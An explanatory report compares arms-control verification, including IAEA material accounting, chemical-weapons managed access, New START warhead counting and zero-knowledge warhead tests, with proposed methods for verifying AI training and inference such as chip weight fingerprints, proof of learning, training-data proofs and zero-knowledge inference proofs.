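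The IAEA's method resembles a stock audit. A country declares how much uranium and plutonium each facility holds, the operator keeps accounts, and inspectors compare the accounts with what is in the building. They count containers, weigh them and measure their radiation. They aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", which is roughly enough for one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. Critics say a bomb could need much less. The faster a country could turn a material into a weapon, the more often inspectors come, typically every one, three or twelve months.

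Inspectors cannot measure everything precisely, so they combine two kinds of check. Quick, rough measurements of many containers would reveal a large theft from any of them. To catch someone who skims a little from many containers, inspectors measure a random sample very precisely. Suppose someone has skimmed from 100 of 1,000 containers. The chance that 22 randomly chosen containers are all untouched is about 0.9²², or 10%, so a sample of 22 would detect the theft about 90% of the time. The IAEA aims for a detection rate of 90–95% for the most sensitive material.

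Between visits, inspectors rely largely on seals and cameras. If a seal is intact and the video shows that nobody touched the containers, inspectors can rely on their last count instead of repeating it.

Inspectors see quantities, containers and floor plans, but they do not need to see how a centrifuge works, even when they stand near one. The host's staff escort them, and the cameras do not transmit live pictures. In 1998 the IAEA reported that it knew of no substantiated case in which its safeguards information had leaked.

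According to Baker, no country has tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under full IAEA safeguards. The accounts of this material probably deterred some countries that might have cheated, but others built their facilities elsewhere.

### What the accounts missed in Iraq

Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons while IAEA inspectors were visiting the country regularly. Part of the secret programme ran in buildings next to the ones they inspected. Outsiders discovered the programme only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

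The problem lay more in the rules the inspectors followed, which covered declared material in declared facilities, than in any evidence they overlooked. The governments that negotiated those rules around 1970 had assumed that spy agencies would find any secret plants, and many thought wider inspections would intrude too far on national sovereignty. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities under the same kind of agreement.

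After 1991 the IAEA found that it already had useful powers it had not been using, such as swabbing for stray uranium particles, and began using them without waiting for a new treaty. In 1997 it approved a model for a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, under which countries report more of their nuclear activities and inspectors can ask to visit almost any location. Each country had to ratify its own protocol, so this change spread much more slowly, and some countries still have not adopted it.

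The stronger system has a good but short record. Baker knows of no country that has tried to build or run a secret plant for making nuclear fuel or bomb material while under an Additional Protocol. In Iran, inspectors found unexplained uranium particles at three undeclared sites. But the IAEA still relies heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look, and it can be slow to reach a conclusion. For 2021, it was still evaluating whether there were undeclared activities in 60 of the 132 countries that had both agreements in force.

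A regulator that checked only declared training runs would repeat the original mistake of not looking for undeclared ones. Baker and colleagues took their division between declared and undeclared runs partly from the IAEA, which checks separately whether a declaration is correct and whether it is complete. Regulators also benefit from having broad legal powers before they need them. A legislature could give an AI regulator the right to visit undeclared data centres now, even if the regulator expects to use it rarely.

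Even a false declaration can help inspectors, because they can compare it with other records. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals. But the shipping documents listed the barite's purpose as acid filtration, and Syria stopped the deliveries after Israel bombed a suspected reactor.

### Managed access at a chemical site

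The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, covers an industry with many secrets and many legitimate uses for dangerous chemicals. Companies declare relevant plants and accept routine inspections. A member state that suspects another of cheating can also request a challenge inspection at short notice, including at undeclared sites.

The host has to let the inspectors in, but it can manage what they see. The convention's rules allow it to take these precautions:

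- remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and displays, and log off computers
- limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals on the convention's lists
- ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings or rooms instead of seeing them all
- end the visit after 84 hours, unless it agrees to an extension

If the host keeps something from the inspectors, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in another way.

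Inspectors learn less about a site if they can enter only some of its rooms, and if they choose the rooms themselves, the host can't know in advance where to hide things. If they pick 20 rooms out of 100 at random, they have only a 20% chance of entering the one room that contains a banned chemical. If making the chemical takes five rooms, they have about a two in three chance of entering at least one of them.

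An AI company could adopt some of these arrangements easily. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors could examine randomly chosen chips or racks to see whether anyone had tampered with their monitoring equipment. But covering screens and logging off computers would hide much more of the evidence at an AI company than at a chemical plant. A nerve agent can leave residue on a pipe that inspectors can find even when the screens are off, while the best evidence about a training run is in the computer files. An inspector of AI training would have to see some of those files or have the host run an agreed search of them.

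No state is known to have ever requested a challenge inspection under the convention. In the convention's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never requested an inspection. A government may hesitate because a request is a public accusation, could expose an intelligence source, and would embarrass the government if inspectors found nothing. AI regulators would do better to make surprise visits routine and choose some sites at random, so that a visit does not imply guilt.

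Industry may also resist any inspections. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against a proposed inspection system for biological weapons because they feared losing trade secrets. AI developers have at least as much to lose, so an agreed list of what they may conceal from inspectors would probably make inspections easier to accept.

### Counting warheads under a cover

The United States and the Soviet Union began limiting their nuclear weapons in 1972 without inspections. The Soviets refused them for fear of spying, so each side relied mainly on satellites. By the time of New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, each country allowed the other's inspectors onto its missile bases.

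New START limited the US and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* reports that the two countries exchanged data on their forces twice a year and that the treaty provided for 18 on-site inspections annually. Because each country reported its weapons base by base, inspectors could expose a false report by visiting a single base. If each had declared only a national total, inspectors would have needed to know about most of its bases to disprove it.

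New START was the first treaty to let inspectors count the warheads on a missile directly, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Earlier rules had assigned a standard number of warheads to each type of missile. Under New START, the host opened the front of the missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so inspectors could count the bulges but could not see the design.

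The two countries also agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites, which helped them look for weapons outside the declared bases. Satellites covered the whole country but could not see inside a missile, so the countries relied on inspectors to count the warheads inside missiles at the few bases they visited each year.

These methods worked only while both governments wanted them to. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that the United States had not responded to a Russian offer to keep observing the main limits informally. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* mentions a report of last-minute talks on keeping the limits, but that report did not indicate whether inspections would continue.

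An earlier treaty on medium-range missiles collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of violations. In *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) argue that this happened partly because the two governments did not make full use of a joint commission for resolving disputes. They also argue that governments find it harder to back down once an accusation becomes public. An AI agreement would need a similar private channel, because a discrepancy in reported computing will not always mean cheating.

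### Reducing a measurement to yes or no

Future treaties may require inspectors to confirm that an object is a real warhead, for example before a country dismantles it. Counting bulges under a cover would not be enough, because a country could dismantle dummies and keep the real weapons.

Plutonium and highly enriched uranium give off radiation that can identify them, but a detailed measurement could also reveal how a warhead works. An information barrier between the detector and the inspector processes the measurement and shows only a result, such as a green light for "yes" or a red light for "no".

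The device can check whether the object has agreed attributes, such as a neutron emission rate within a set range. If the range is too narrow, a green light reveals sensitive details, and if it is too wide, other radioactive material can pass the test. The device can instead compare the object with a template, a set of measurements from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

Both sides then have to trust the device. The host worries that it secretly records the full measurement, while the inspector worries that it gives a passing result whatever is inside. The more electronics it contains, the harder it is to rule out either possibility. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue that information barriers make inspection systems much more complicated and may reduce confidence in the result.

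The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on an information barrier system from 1996 to 2002. They stopped as political interest faded, before resolving how to authenticate the equipment. Mayhew and colleagues describe some of the technology as fairly mature, but no country has used it under a treaty. The secure enclaves that testers use to keep AI models and test questions private are also information barriers, and they raise the same question of whether to trust whoever built the equipment.

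### A warhead test with no secret to protect

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes using an idea from cryptography to verify warheads without recording the secret. Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains the method by comparing the detectors to buckets.

Suppose a host claims that two closed cups contain the same number of marbles, but will not say how many. Each contains 60. The host puts 40 marbles into each of two buckets without letting the inspector see. The inspector then decides which cup to empty into which bucket. Both buckets end up with 100 marbles, the total the two sides agreed on in advance. The inspector learns that the cups matched, but not how many marbles they held.

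Now suppose one cup is a fake and contains only 50 marbles. The host could put 40 marbles in one bucket and 50 in the other, and hope the inspector pairs each cup with the bucket that brings the total to 100. If she swaps them, which happens half the time, the totals are 110 and 90 and the host is caught. After five rounds with fresh buckets, the host has a 3% chance of going undetected. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

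In the real test, the host fires a beam of neutrons through the warhead at a set of detectors. Each detector is a tube of gel full of tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The bubbles remain, so the host can secretly preload each detector with as many as the warhead is expected to block:

preloaded bubbles + bubbles from neutrons that pass through the warhead = *N*

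A genuine warhead produces a count of about *N*, the number expected with nothing in the beam, in every detector, so the counts form no image of its insides. The detectors also have no electronics, which leaves less for either side to tamper with.

The random variation in the counts must not reveal anything either. If *N* is 1,200 and the host is honest, a count will typically differ from *N* by about 35, the square root of 1,200. The host has to create the preload with neutrons too, so that it varies naturally. If the host added an exact number of bubbles instead, the total would vary less behind the thicker parts of the warhead, and an inspector who saw many tests could work out its shape.

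An inspection would include at least one reference warhead that the inspector trusts, perhaps because she picked it from a deployed missile. She then randomly assigns the preloaded detectors to the reference and the other items. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, calculate the cheating host's best chance of escaping detection in one round:

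chance of escape = 1/*n* + *β*(1 − 1/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of items, including the reference, and *β* is the chance that a mismatched item passes the test by luck. With ten items and a *β* of 10%, a cheating host goes undetected 19% of the time. If the rounds are independent, that chance falls below 4% after two rounds and below 1% after three. Cheating also puts the host's own secrets at risk, because a mismatch leaves a pattern in the detectors that may reveal something about the real warhead.

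The 2014 proposal relied on computer simulations. Philippe and colleagues then tested it physically, using two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium in place of a warhead and a row of seven detectors behind them. They repeated each test ten times. When the hidden cubes matched the reference, the counts varied no more than chance would predict. When the team reversed the pattern, or added or removed one steel cube, the detectors showed the change unmistakably. Replacing a steel cube with an aluminium one was harder to detect. A matching item would produce a result that unusual about 1.3% of the time, so an inspector would want to repeat the test.

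The experiment showed that the principle works on simple objects from one angle. It did not involve nuclear material, and a real inspection would need several angles and neutron energies. The test also shows only that items match the reference, so the result is worthless if the reference is fake. Mayhew and colleagues find the approach promising but warn that its complexity, and officials' unfamiliarity with it, could hinder its use.

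Researchers have since applied the mathematical version to treaty records. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents a prototype that uses commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to track warheads without disclosing sensitive operational data. An AI developer might use similar proofs for its training records, but it would need an equivalent of the reference warhead to tie those records to what its chips did.

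### Can inspectors count computing as they count plutonium?

In a 2023 study, Baker argues that the main foreseeable problems with verifying large-scale AI training could become no harder than those arms inspectors have already solved. But first, someone must develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and governments must set up an initial inspection system that they can expand later.

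Chips have some of the qualities that make nuclear material easy to track. They are specialised, only a few companies can make the best ones, and large clusters are hard to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that inspectors could be ready in less than a year to count chips by their unique identifiers. It estimates that they could be ready in less than two years to jointly monitor everything that enters or leaves a data centre, as American and Soviet inspectors once did at missile factories.

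The comparison becomes weaker when inspectors want to know what the chips did.

| | Nuclear material | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, by weight and radiation | Yes, by unique identifier | No, since anyone with access can make perfect copies |
| Can they detect it from outside? | Sometimes, from radiation or stray particles | Large data centres are visible, but a few smuggled chips are not | No |
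| Does it show what someone used it for? | Often, because enrichment changes the material | No | Only partly, through testing |
| How much matters? | About 8 kg of plutonium | Fewer chips each year | One copy |

Uranium enriched for a bomb is physically different from uranium enriched for a power plant, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors in a data centre would find no physical trace to distinguish permitted from prohibited computing. The same chip can serve customers in the morning and train a secret model in the afternoon. Counting chips therefore gives inspectors an upper limit on how much training a company could have done, but does not show what the chips were used for.

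Periodic inspections might also come too late. A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips can complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in about a month, so an inspector who came every three months might arrive after an undeclared run had finished. A late inspection could still find that plutonium was missing from a store, but a count of the chips wouldn't reveal the run because they would all still be in their racks. Inspectors would therefore need a continuous record from the data centre, with some protection against tampering, like the one the IAEA gets from its seals and cameras.

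The amount that matters also keeps changing. At 40% utilisation, about 3,200 H100s could complete the same run in 90 days. If training efficiency improves sixfold in a year, as researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind estimate, about 540 of those chips could then produce an equally capable model in the same time. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to revise its definition every year, whereas the IAEA can keep its own for decades because the amount of plutonium in a bomb changes far more slowly.

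Model weights have no good equivalent in nuclear arms control because they are easy to copy. A country can dismantle a warhead in front of inspectors, but a company that deletes a model in front of them may have another copy on a hard drive. Inspectors could confirm that a particular data centre no longer runs the model, which is useful but much less final than dismantling a warhead.

Some later writers doubt that arms control is a good guide. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that treaty inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and argues that nobody has a comparable way to detect harmful AI behaviour before it happens. This is a sound objection to a treaty that bans "dangerous models", but Baker's argument concerns how much computing a country used and for what, which is easier to check.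 The stronger reason for doubt is that much of the equipment Baker's plan depends on did not exist in 2023. Two years later, Baker and colleagues wrote that many of the necessary technologies still had to be built or tested against attack.

Governments could also change the hardware so that permitted and restricted uses look different. The START treaty of 1991 required different types of missile to have features that inspectors could tell apart. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a similar proposal for AI systems. For example, a manufacturer could make some chips work together only in small groups, which would make them useful for serving customers but impractical for a large training run. Inspectors could then concentrate on the other chips.

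### Rival states and domestic regulators

Treaty inspectors have to assume that an entire government may be helping to deceive them. It can forge records, order engineers to lie and prevent its courts from investigating. The inspectors' main remedy is to report the problem to other governments, which may do nothing. Inspectors therefore need physical evidence that would convince a suspicious rival.

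A domestic regulator deals with a company that has to obey the law. Suppose a developer says it used a cluster to serve customers for three months, and the regulator suspects a secret training run. The regulator can compare the developer's logs with its customers' bills and question engineers separately. If the law allows it, a court can order the company to hand over messages and punish anyone who lies. These steps wouldn't prove mathematically what the chips did, but they would make a lie much harder to maintain.

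The company is also likely to have fewer technical means of cheating than a state. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) expects companies mainly to alter software or disguise workloads, while a state could take chips apart in specialist laboratories or have a manufacturer build in a secret weakness. It concludes that domestic regulators could rely largely on tools that exist or are nearly ready, such as cloud records and customer checks. The tools needed for a treaty between rivals might take six to eight years or more to develop and deploy widely.

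The IAEA can report that it was unable to verify a country's declaration, even if it cannot prove that the country is building a bomb. Domestic regulators could borrow this rule. A court would usually require more than an unverified declaration to punish a company, but a law could require developers to keep specified records of large training runs and make a missing record an offence in itself. The regulator would then have to prove only that the record was missing.

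The European Union is between a domestic regulator and a treaty inspector. It has legal power over American developers, but many of their engineers, records and data centres are beyond its reach. If the US government told the companies not to answer the EU's questions, European courts would have little power to make their American staff talk. The EU could then restrict a model because regulators couldn't check it, or rely on technical evidence strong enough to use without witnesses.

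## Can a developer prove how a model was trained without handing it over?

A training run could itself provide strong technical evidence of how a model was trained. Each step changes the model's weights, and the new values depend on the developer's data, code and random numbers. If the developer keeps good records, a checker can test them against the weights. Trusted machines can rerun parts of the training, or the developer can supply a mathematical proof that it did the work as described. Researchers have built both kinds of tools for small models, for fine-tuning and for checking a model's answers, but nobody has yet proved how a frontier model was trained.

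### Fingerprints of the weights on each chip

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a system for catching large training runs that break a rule, while keeping the developer's code, data and weights confidential. (Chinchilla was an early DeepMind language model.) It would work like this:

1. At random moments, the chip's built-in control software pauses the chip and computes a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. The chip keeps the fingerprint and the developer stores the weights. The moments have to be random because the developer could otherwise load false weights just beforehand.
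2. The developer keeps a training transcript of every run and gives the regulator fingerprints of it.
3. Governments maintain a register of who owns each AI chip, and inspectors pick chips from it at random.
4. The inspectors confirm each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the stored fingerprints. They can visit the data centre or have the chips sent to a neutral site.
5. For each fingerprint, the developer has to produce a transcript that explains it. The developer loads the transcript onto a "trusted cluster", a group of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster checks the transcript against the fingerprints and reruns parts of the training.
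6. If the transcript passes, other programs on the cluster check whether the run followed the rules, for example by searching the data for material on cyberattacks. The inspectors see only the results.

Each chip holds only a slice of a large model's weights, and the fingerprint of a slice is uninformative by itself. But a slice contains millions or billions of numbers, so a different training run would almost certainly produce different ones. A developer that had used the chip for a secret run would have to reveal that run's transcript, forge one or admit that it had none.

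Developers would need transcripts even for small experiments, because without one inspectors can't tell whether a slice came from a small run or a huge one. Keeping these transcripts would be a heavy burden, since a single checkpoint may take up terabytes. AI chips also run other programs, such as climate models, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell these apart from training. Until someone finds one, regulators would have to exempt some chips, and inspectors would learn nothing about what those chips did.

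Shavit published a design with a list of unsolved problems, the hardest of which was how to check a transcript. The design also depends on security features that prevent the chips' logs from being falsified, and many chips already on the market in 2023 lacked those features.

### How many chips inspectors need to check

Inspectors can sample chips much as the IAEA samples containers of nuclear material. If a developer uses a share *f* of its chips for a secret run, an inspector who picks *n* chips at random misses it only when none of them took part, which has a probability of (1 − *f*)ⁿ. So:

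chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a training run occupies 1% of the chips and an inspector checks 300 at random, she has about a 95% chance of detecting it, because the chance that she misses it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Her chance of detecting it would be 63% with 100 chips and 99% with 460.

The number of chips an inspector must check depends on the training run's share of the developer's chips. A run on 1,000 chips uses 1% of a fleet of 100,000, so 300 random checks are enough for a 95% chance of including at least one of the run's chips. In a fleet of a million, the same run uses 0.1% of the chips, and the inspector needs about 3,000 checks.

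The formula assumes that every log is readable and has not been falsified. In Shavit's example, a chip records a fingerprint every ten days on average, so a chip that spends a month on a secret training run has a 5% chance of recording none. Even so, checking 300 chips detects the run 94% of the time. Missing logs are a much bigger problem. A sample of 300 chips includes only three from the secret run on average, so the developer could avoid detection by claiming that those three had broken down. If the inspector just picked three replacements, her sample would be worthless. A regulator would have to treat a missing log as a failed inspection, or at least as a reason to investigate much more closely.

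Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would need to check each year to have a 90% chance of detecting a training run within 30 days of its end. For a company with 100,000 H100s and a run of about 10²⁵ operations, the answer was 771. For a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, it was about 232,000. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, the second case would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021.

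These figures cover only runs at least twice as large as the rule allows, because fingerprints taken before a run crosses the limit aren't evidence of a violation. The figures also become outdated as training gets more efficient. If efficiency rose sixfold a year, the staff of 232 would have to grow to about 1,400 within a year. Several companies could also each lend a few chips to a shared run. To catch this, inspectors would have to sample all the companies' chips as one fleet, which Shavit thinks is feasible only for the largest runs.

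### Rerunning part of the training

Shavit took the idea of rerunning segments from "proof of learning", which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 to settle disputes over who owns a model. Whoever trained the model should have its intermediate checkpoints, and a thief should not. The checker picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, starts from the earlier one, trains on the data that the transcript lists for that segment, and compares the result with the later one. The segment passes if the two sets of weights are close enough:

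distance between rerun weights and reported weights < *ε*

Here *ε* is a small tolerance for honest differences between the two runs.

How much training a checker must rerun depends on how many checkpoints the developer kept. Suppose a developer kept all of the roughly 1,800 checkpoints from a run like K2-Horizon's largest and falsified 5% of the segments between them. A checker who reran 59 random segments, about 3% of the training, would have a 95% chance of finding a false one. Keeping only one checkpoint in twenty, as the K2 Team usually did, would leave 90 longer segments. If five of those were false, the checker would have to rerun 40 of them, or 44% of the training, to have the same chance.

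Other researchers soon found ways to forge these proofs. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes two kinds of attack. A forger can choose "random" starting weights that are already close to the finished model and invent a short history that leads from one to the other. Or the forger can add noise to the training examples, chosen so that each step moves the weights in the direction the false history requires. Every segment of such a forgery can pass a rerun even though the history as a whole is false.

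A regulator also faces a tougher opponent than the one Jia and colleagues considered. Theirs is a thief who has stolen a model, lacks its real transcript, and wants to forge one for less than the training cost. A developer hiding a forbidden run has the real transcript to work from and might be willing to spend twice the cost of the run to conceal it.

### Checking the data against what the model remembers

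Choi and colleagues define a stricter test, "proof of training data". The developer has to convince a checker that particular data produced the model, and that honest training on other data could not have produced the same weights.

To block forgeries, the proposed scheme requires the developer to fix the random seed and the order of the data before training. The seed is a short number that a known program uses to generate the starting weights, so the checker can regenerate them and confirm that nobody hand-picked them. Fixing the data in advance makes tailored examples much harder to use, because nobody yet knows which weights the run will produce. Shavit points out that this does not extend easily to reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own data during training. A developer could commit to each batch of that data just before using it, but this leaves more opportunity for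 forgery than a commitment made at the start.

Choi and colleagues also found a cheap way to test segments without rerunning them. A model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, and then gradually forgets it. They measure this with a simple score:

memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on the document

A high score means that the model predicts the document better than expected. In experiments with GPT-2 and with Pythia models of up to a billion parameters, a document's score was, on average, highest at the checkpoint right after the model trained on it. The effect was clearer in the larger models. If a developer invents a checkpoint, or claims that the model trained on certain data in March when it actually did so in May, the score will peak in the wrong place or not at all.

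The checker can use the same score to estimate the most data the developer could have skipped. The checker measures how much the score of each claimed document jumped during a segment, does the same for documents the model never saw, and finds the cutoff that 10% of the unseen documents fall below. About 10% of any skipped documents should also fall below that cutoff, but very few of the documents the model really trained on should. If 4% of the claimed documents fall below it, the developer could have skipped at most about 40% of the segment, even if all of those low-scoring documents were skipped.

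The checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computing used for training, but they have a serious weakness for a regulator worried about dangerous material. Choi and colleagues accept that a check that uses a practical amount of computing will almost certainly miss a few added or removed documents, and they concentrate on catching lies about a substantial share of the data. A developer could therefore describe 99.9% of its data truthfully and leave out a small collection of papers on pathogens. The methods are also rules of thumb that have defeated the known attacks but aren't guaranteed to defeat new ones. The checker sees the data and the weights, so the developer would have to trust the checker or use something like Shavit's trusted cluster.

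### Why a rerun never quite matches

Computers round numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. In a common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format can't represent 100,000,001 and drops the final 1. Subtracting first, as in (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1, gives 1. An AI chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can change from one run to the next, and a different type of chip may divide up the sum differently. Each difference is tiny, but every training step builds on the last, so two runs with the same data and code gradually diverge.

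That is why proof of learning needs the tolerance *ε*. It must be large enough for honest developers to pass but not so large that forged proofs can pass too. Shavit expects that keeping a trusted cluster compatible with the developer's machines may also be quite hard.

A developer can force its chips to add numbers in a fixed order. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, reports that this slows the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6% to 8.2%. Fixing the order is harder for models so large that developers split individual layers across several chips. For that kind of training, the existing settings that guarantee identical results reduce the speed at which the chips exchange data by 64% to 89%.

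Jin and colleagues keep the tolerance but make the reruns much smaller. They built AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model they are not allowed to see. The provider divides training into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers for a few steps, and records fingerprints at the edges of each block as it trains. Afterwards the customer picks some blocks, and a secure enclave on the provider's side reruns them and compares the results. A block is small enough for an enclave on an ordinary processor, even when the whole model is too large. Jin and colleagues tested AFTUNE on several open models and report that it slowed training only a little.

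AFTUNE does not need a separate trusted cluster, but it starts from a base model whose fingerprint the customer already trusts and uses data the customer supplies. A regulator usually wants to know how the base model was made and which data went into it. The enclave also has to withstand tampering by the company that owns the machine, a problem Jin and colleagues leave aside.

### Replacing the rerun with a proof

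A checker can sometimes confirm a calculation without repeating it. Suppose a developer says that it multiplied two large tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, and got *C*. The checker picks a random column of numbers, *r*, and tests whether:

*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

If *C* is wrong anywhere, the two sides will almost certainly differ. For tables with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, standard multiplication takes 10¹² steps and the test takes about 3 × 10⁸, over 3,000 times fewer. This saving is useful because most of the work in a neural network is multiplying tables like these.

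The checker still sees all three tables in this test. A zero-knowledge proof hides the numbers and applies similar random tests to a whole calculation. The developer commits to the weights, inputs and intermediate results, and converts the calculation into equations so that one false step would make almost every random test fail. The developer then answers the tests in a masked form that the checker can compare with the commitments. The checker needs neither a copy of the model nor a trusted cluster, and learns only that the calculation was right.

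The equations need exact arithmetic, so developers usually have to convert the model to whole numbers first, and the proof then applies to a slightly different model from the original. Producing the proof also takes far more computing than the calculation it verifies. Choi and colleagues rejected the method in 2023 as too slow to be practical, and Jin and colleagues still put the overhead of leading systems at thousands of times the computing needed to run the model.

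### Proofs of a model's answers

Researchers have made the most progress on inference, which means running a finished model to get an answer. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* presented FlashProve, which the company built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. With FlashProve, a provider commits to a model once and can then prove that a particular reply came from it without revealing the weights.

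FlashProve works on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the prover handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to verify. The initial commitment takes 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. Proving a reply takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as producing it.

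The team proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, that the protocol accepts only true statements and reveals nothing about the weights. The proof doesn't show that the program people run matches the protocol in every detail, so someone still has to audit the code.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes some limits of FlashProve. By default, a proof covers only one token, the model's top choice after a given text. An optional setting checks every token in a stored reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve does not check the random sampling that many services use to choose between likely tokens, and a reply that the provider has cut short still passes. The whole-number version of the model also picks a different next token from the 16-bit original 6.8% to 9.4% of the time, depending on the text.

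Solberg has a rival system, Sable, which covers whole replies, including random choices and the decision to stop. It works on models with about 32 billion parameters, and a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long to generate as the reply. The proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. Sable therefore suits open models, or a small number of checks by an auditor the developer trusts.

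Both systems require a provider to serve a specially converted model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent researcher's follow-up, tries to remove that requirement. It replaces the conversion with rules for how much rounding each operation may introduce, so a company could leave its normal service unchanged. In tests on five models, the rules wrongly rejected none of about 3.8 million genuine pieces of computation.

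A regulator could use proofs like these to check that customers get the model that evaluators tested. With FlashProve, an evaluator could test a committed model, and the regulator could later demand proofs that replies to customers came from that model. If a company secretly used another model for 1% of its replies, demanding proofs for 300 randomly chosen replies would expose this 95% of the time, as long as the company had to record every reply before learning which ones to prove. Proving one reply in a thousand would add only 7% to 9% to the cost of the service.

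Inference proofs might help verify a ban on training. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes proposals to show that monitored chips only run permitted models and so are not being used for training. This could support a worldwide pause. Lui warns against relying on it too heavily, because a government that wants to limit training rather than ban it would have to check the training itself, which is arguably harder.

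### Proofs of training

Proving that training followed the stated procedure is harder because training also involves calculating how to adjust the weights, over hundreds of thousands of steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe two systems that apply such proofs to training. zkDL handles image-recognition networks with tens of millions of parameters. VeriLoRA handles language models of up to 13 billion parameters, but only for a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of weights, and proving one step takes about 250 seconds. Pre-training the largest K2-Horizon model took 450,000 steps. At that speed, the proofs would take about three and a half years on the same hardware, and each pre-training step is far larger than a fine-tuning step.

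The table compares the systems. The costs are not directly comparable, because the researchers measured them in different ways.

| System | What it proves | Largest model | Reported cost | Built? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | An answer | 81 million parameters | About an hour | Yes |
| zkLLM | One pass through the model | 13 billion | Under 15 minutes | Yes |
| Sable | A whole reply, without full secrecy | About 32 billion | 41–50 times the time needed for the reply | Yes |
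| FlashProve | By default, one token of a reply | 400 billion | 72–94 times the chip time | Yes |
| VeriLoRA | One step of light fine-tuning | 13 billion | About 250 seconds | Yes |
| Design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Sampled parts of a pre-training run | 100 billion to 1 trillion (target) | 2–10% added to the cost of training (estimate) | No |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues get their low estimate by requiring proof of only small samples of the work. Before training, the developer publishes a fingerprint of its training specification, data and starting weights. An auditor then chooses random training examples, and the developer proves that it ran one real training step on them. During the run, the chips fingerprint some intermediate results at every step, while the auditor's own device fingerprints the data passing between machines. Without that device, a developer could invent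 consistent records of training that never happened.

The auditor can then question any step. The developer reloads the weights from that point, repeats the step on its own machines, and proves that randomly chosen numbers agree with the published fingerprints. The auditor would check 4,605 numbers for each result. If 1% of the numbers in a result are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. Unlike most earlier systems, this one would check the rounded arithmetic that the chips performed. Each proof would also include a running total of operations, so a developer that had promised to stay below 10²⁵ operations could not produce a valid proof past that limit.

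For a $100 million run, the extra cost would be $2 million to $10 million, mostly for making the chips produce repeatable results. Storage would be cheap because the developer would keep the weights for only the latest 100 steps, which take up 81 terabytes for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. To check older steps, the auditor would have to require the developer to keep far more, or rely on an exact replay from a saved checkpoint.

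The design has not been built, and most of its figures are estimates, although the paper's title says that such verification "is possible". Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expected in June 2026 that a working version would take about three years, and they list 13 open problems. The riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of how training adjusts the weights in a model with at least a million parameters. They write that nobody has done this. They presumably mean with the chips' own rounded arithmetic, since zkDL handles larger networks using whole numbers. If it is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

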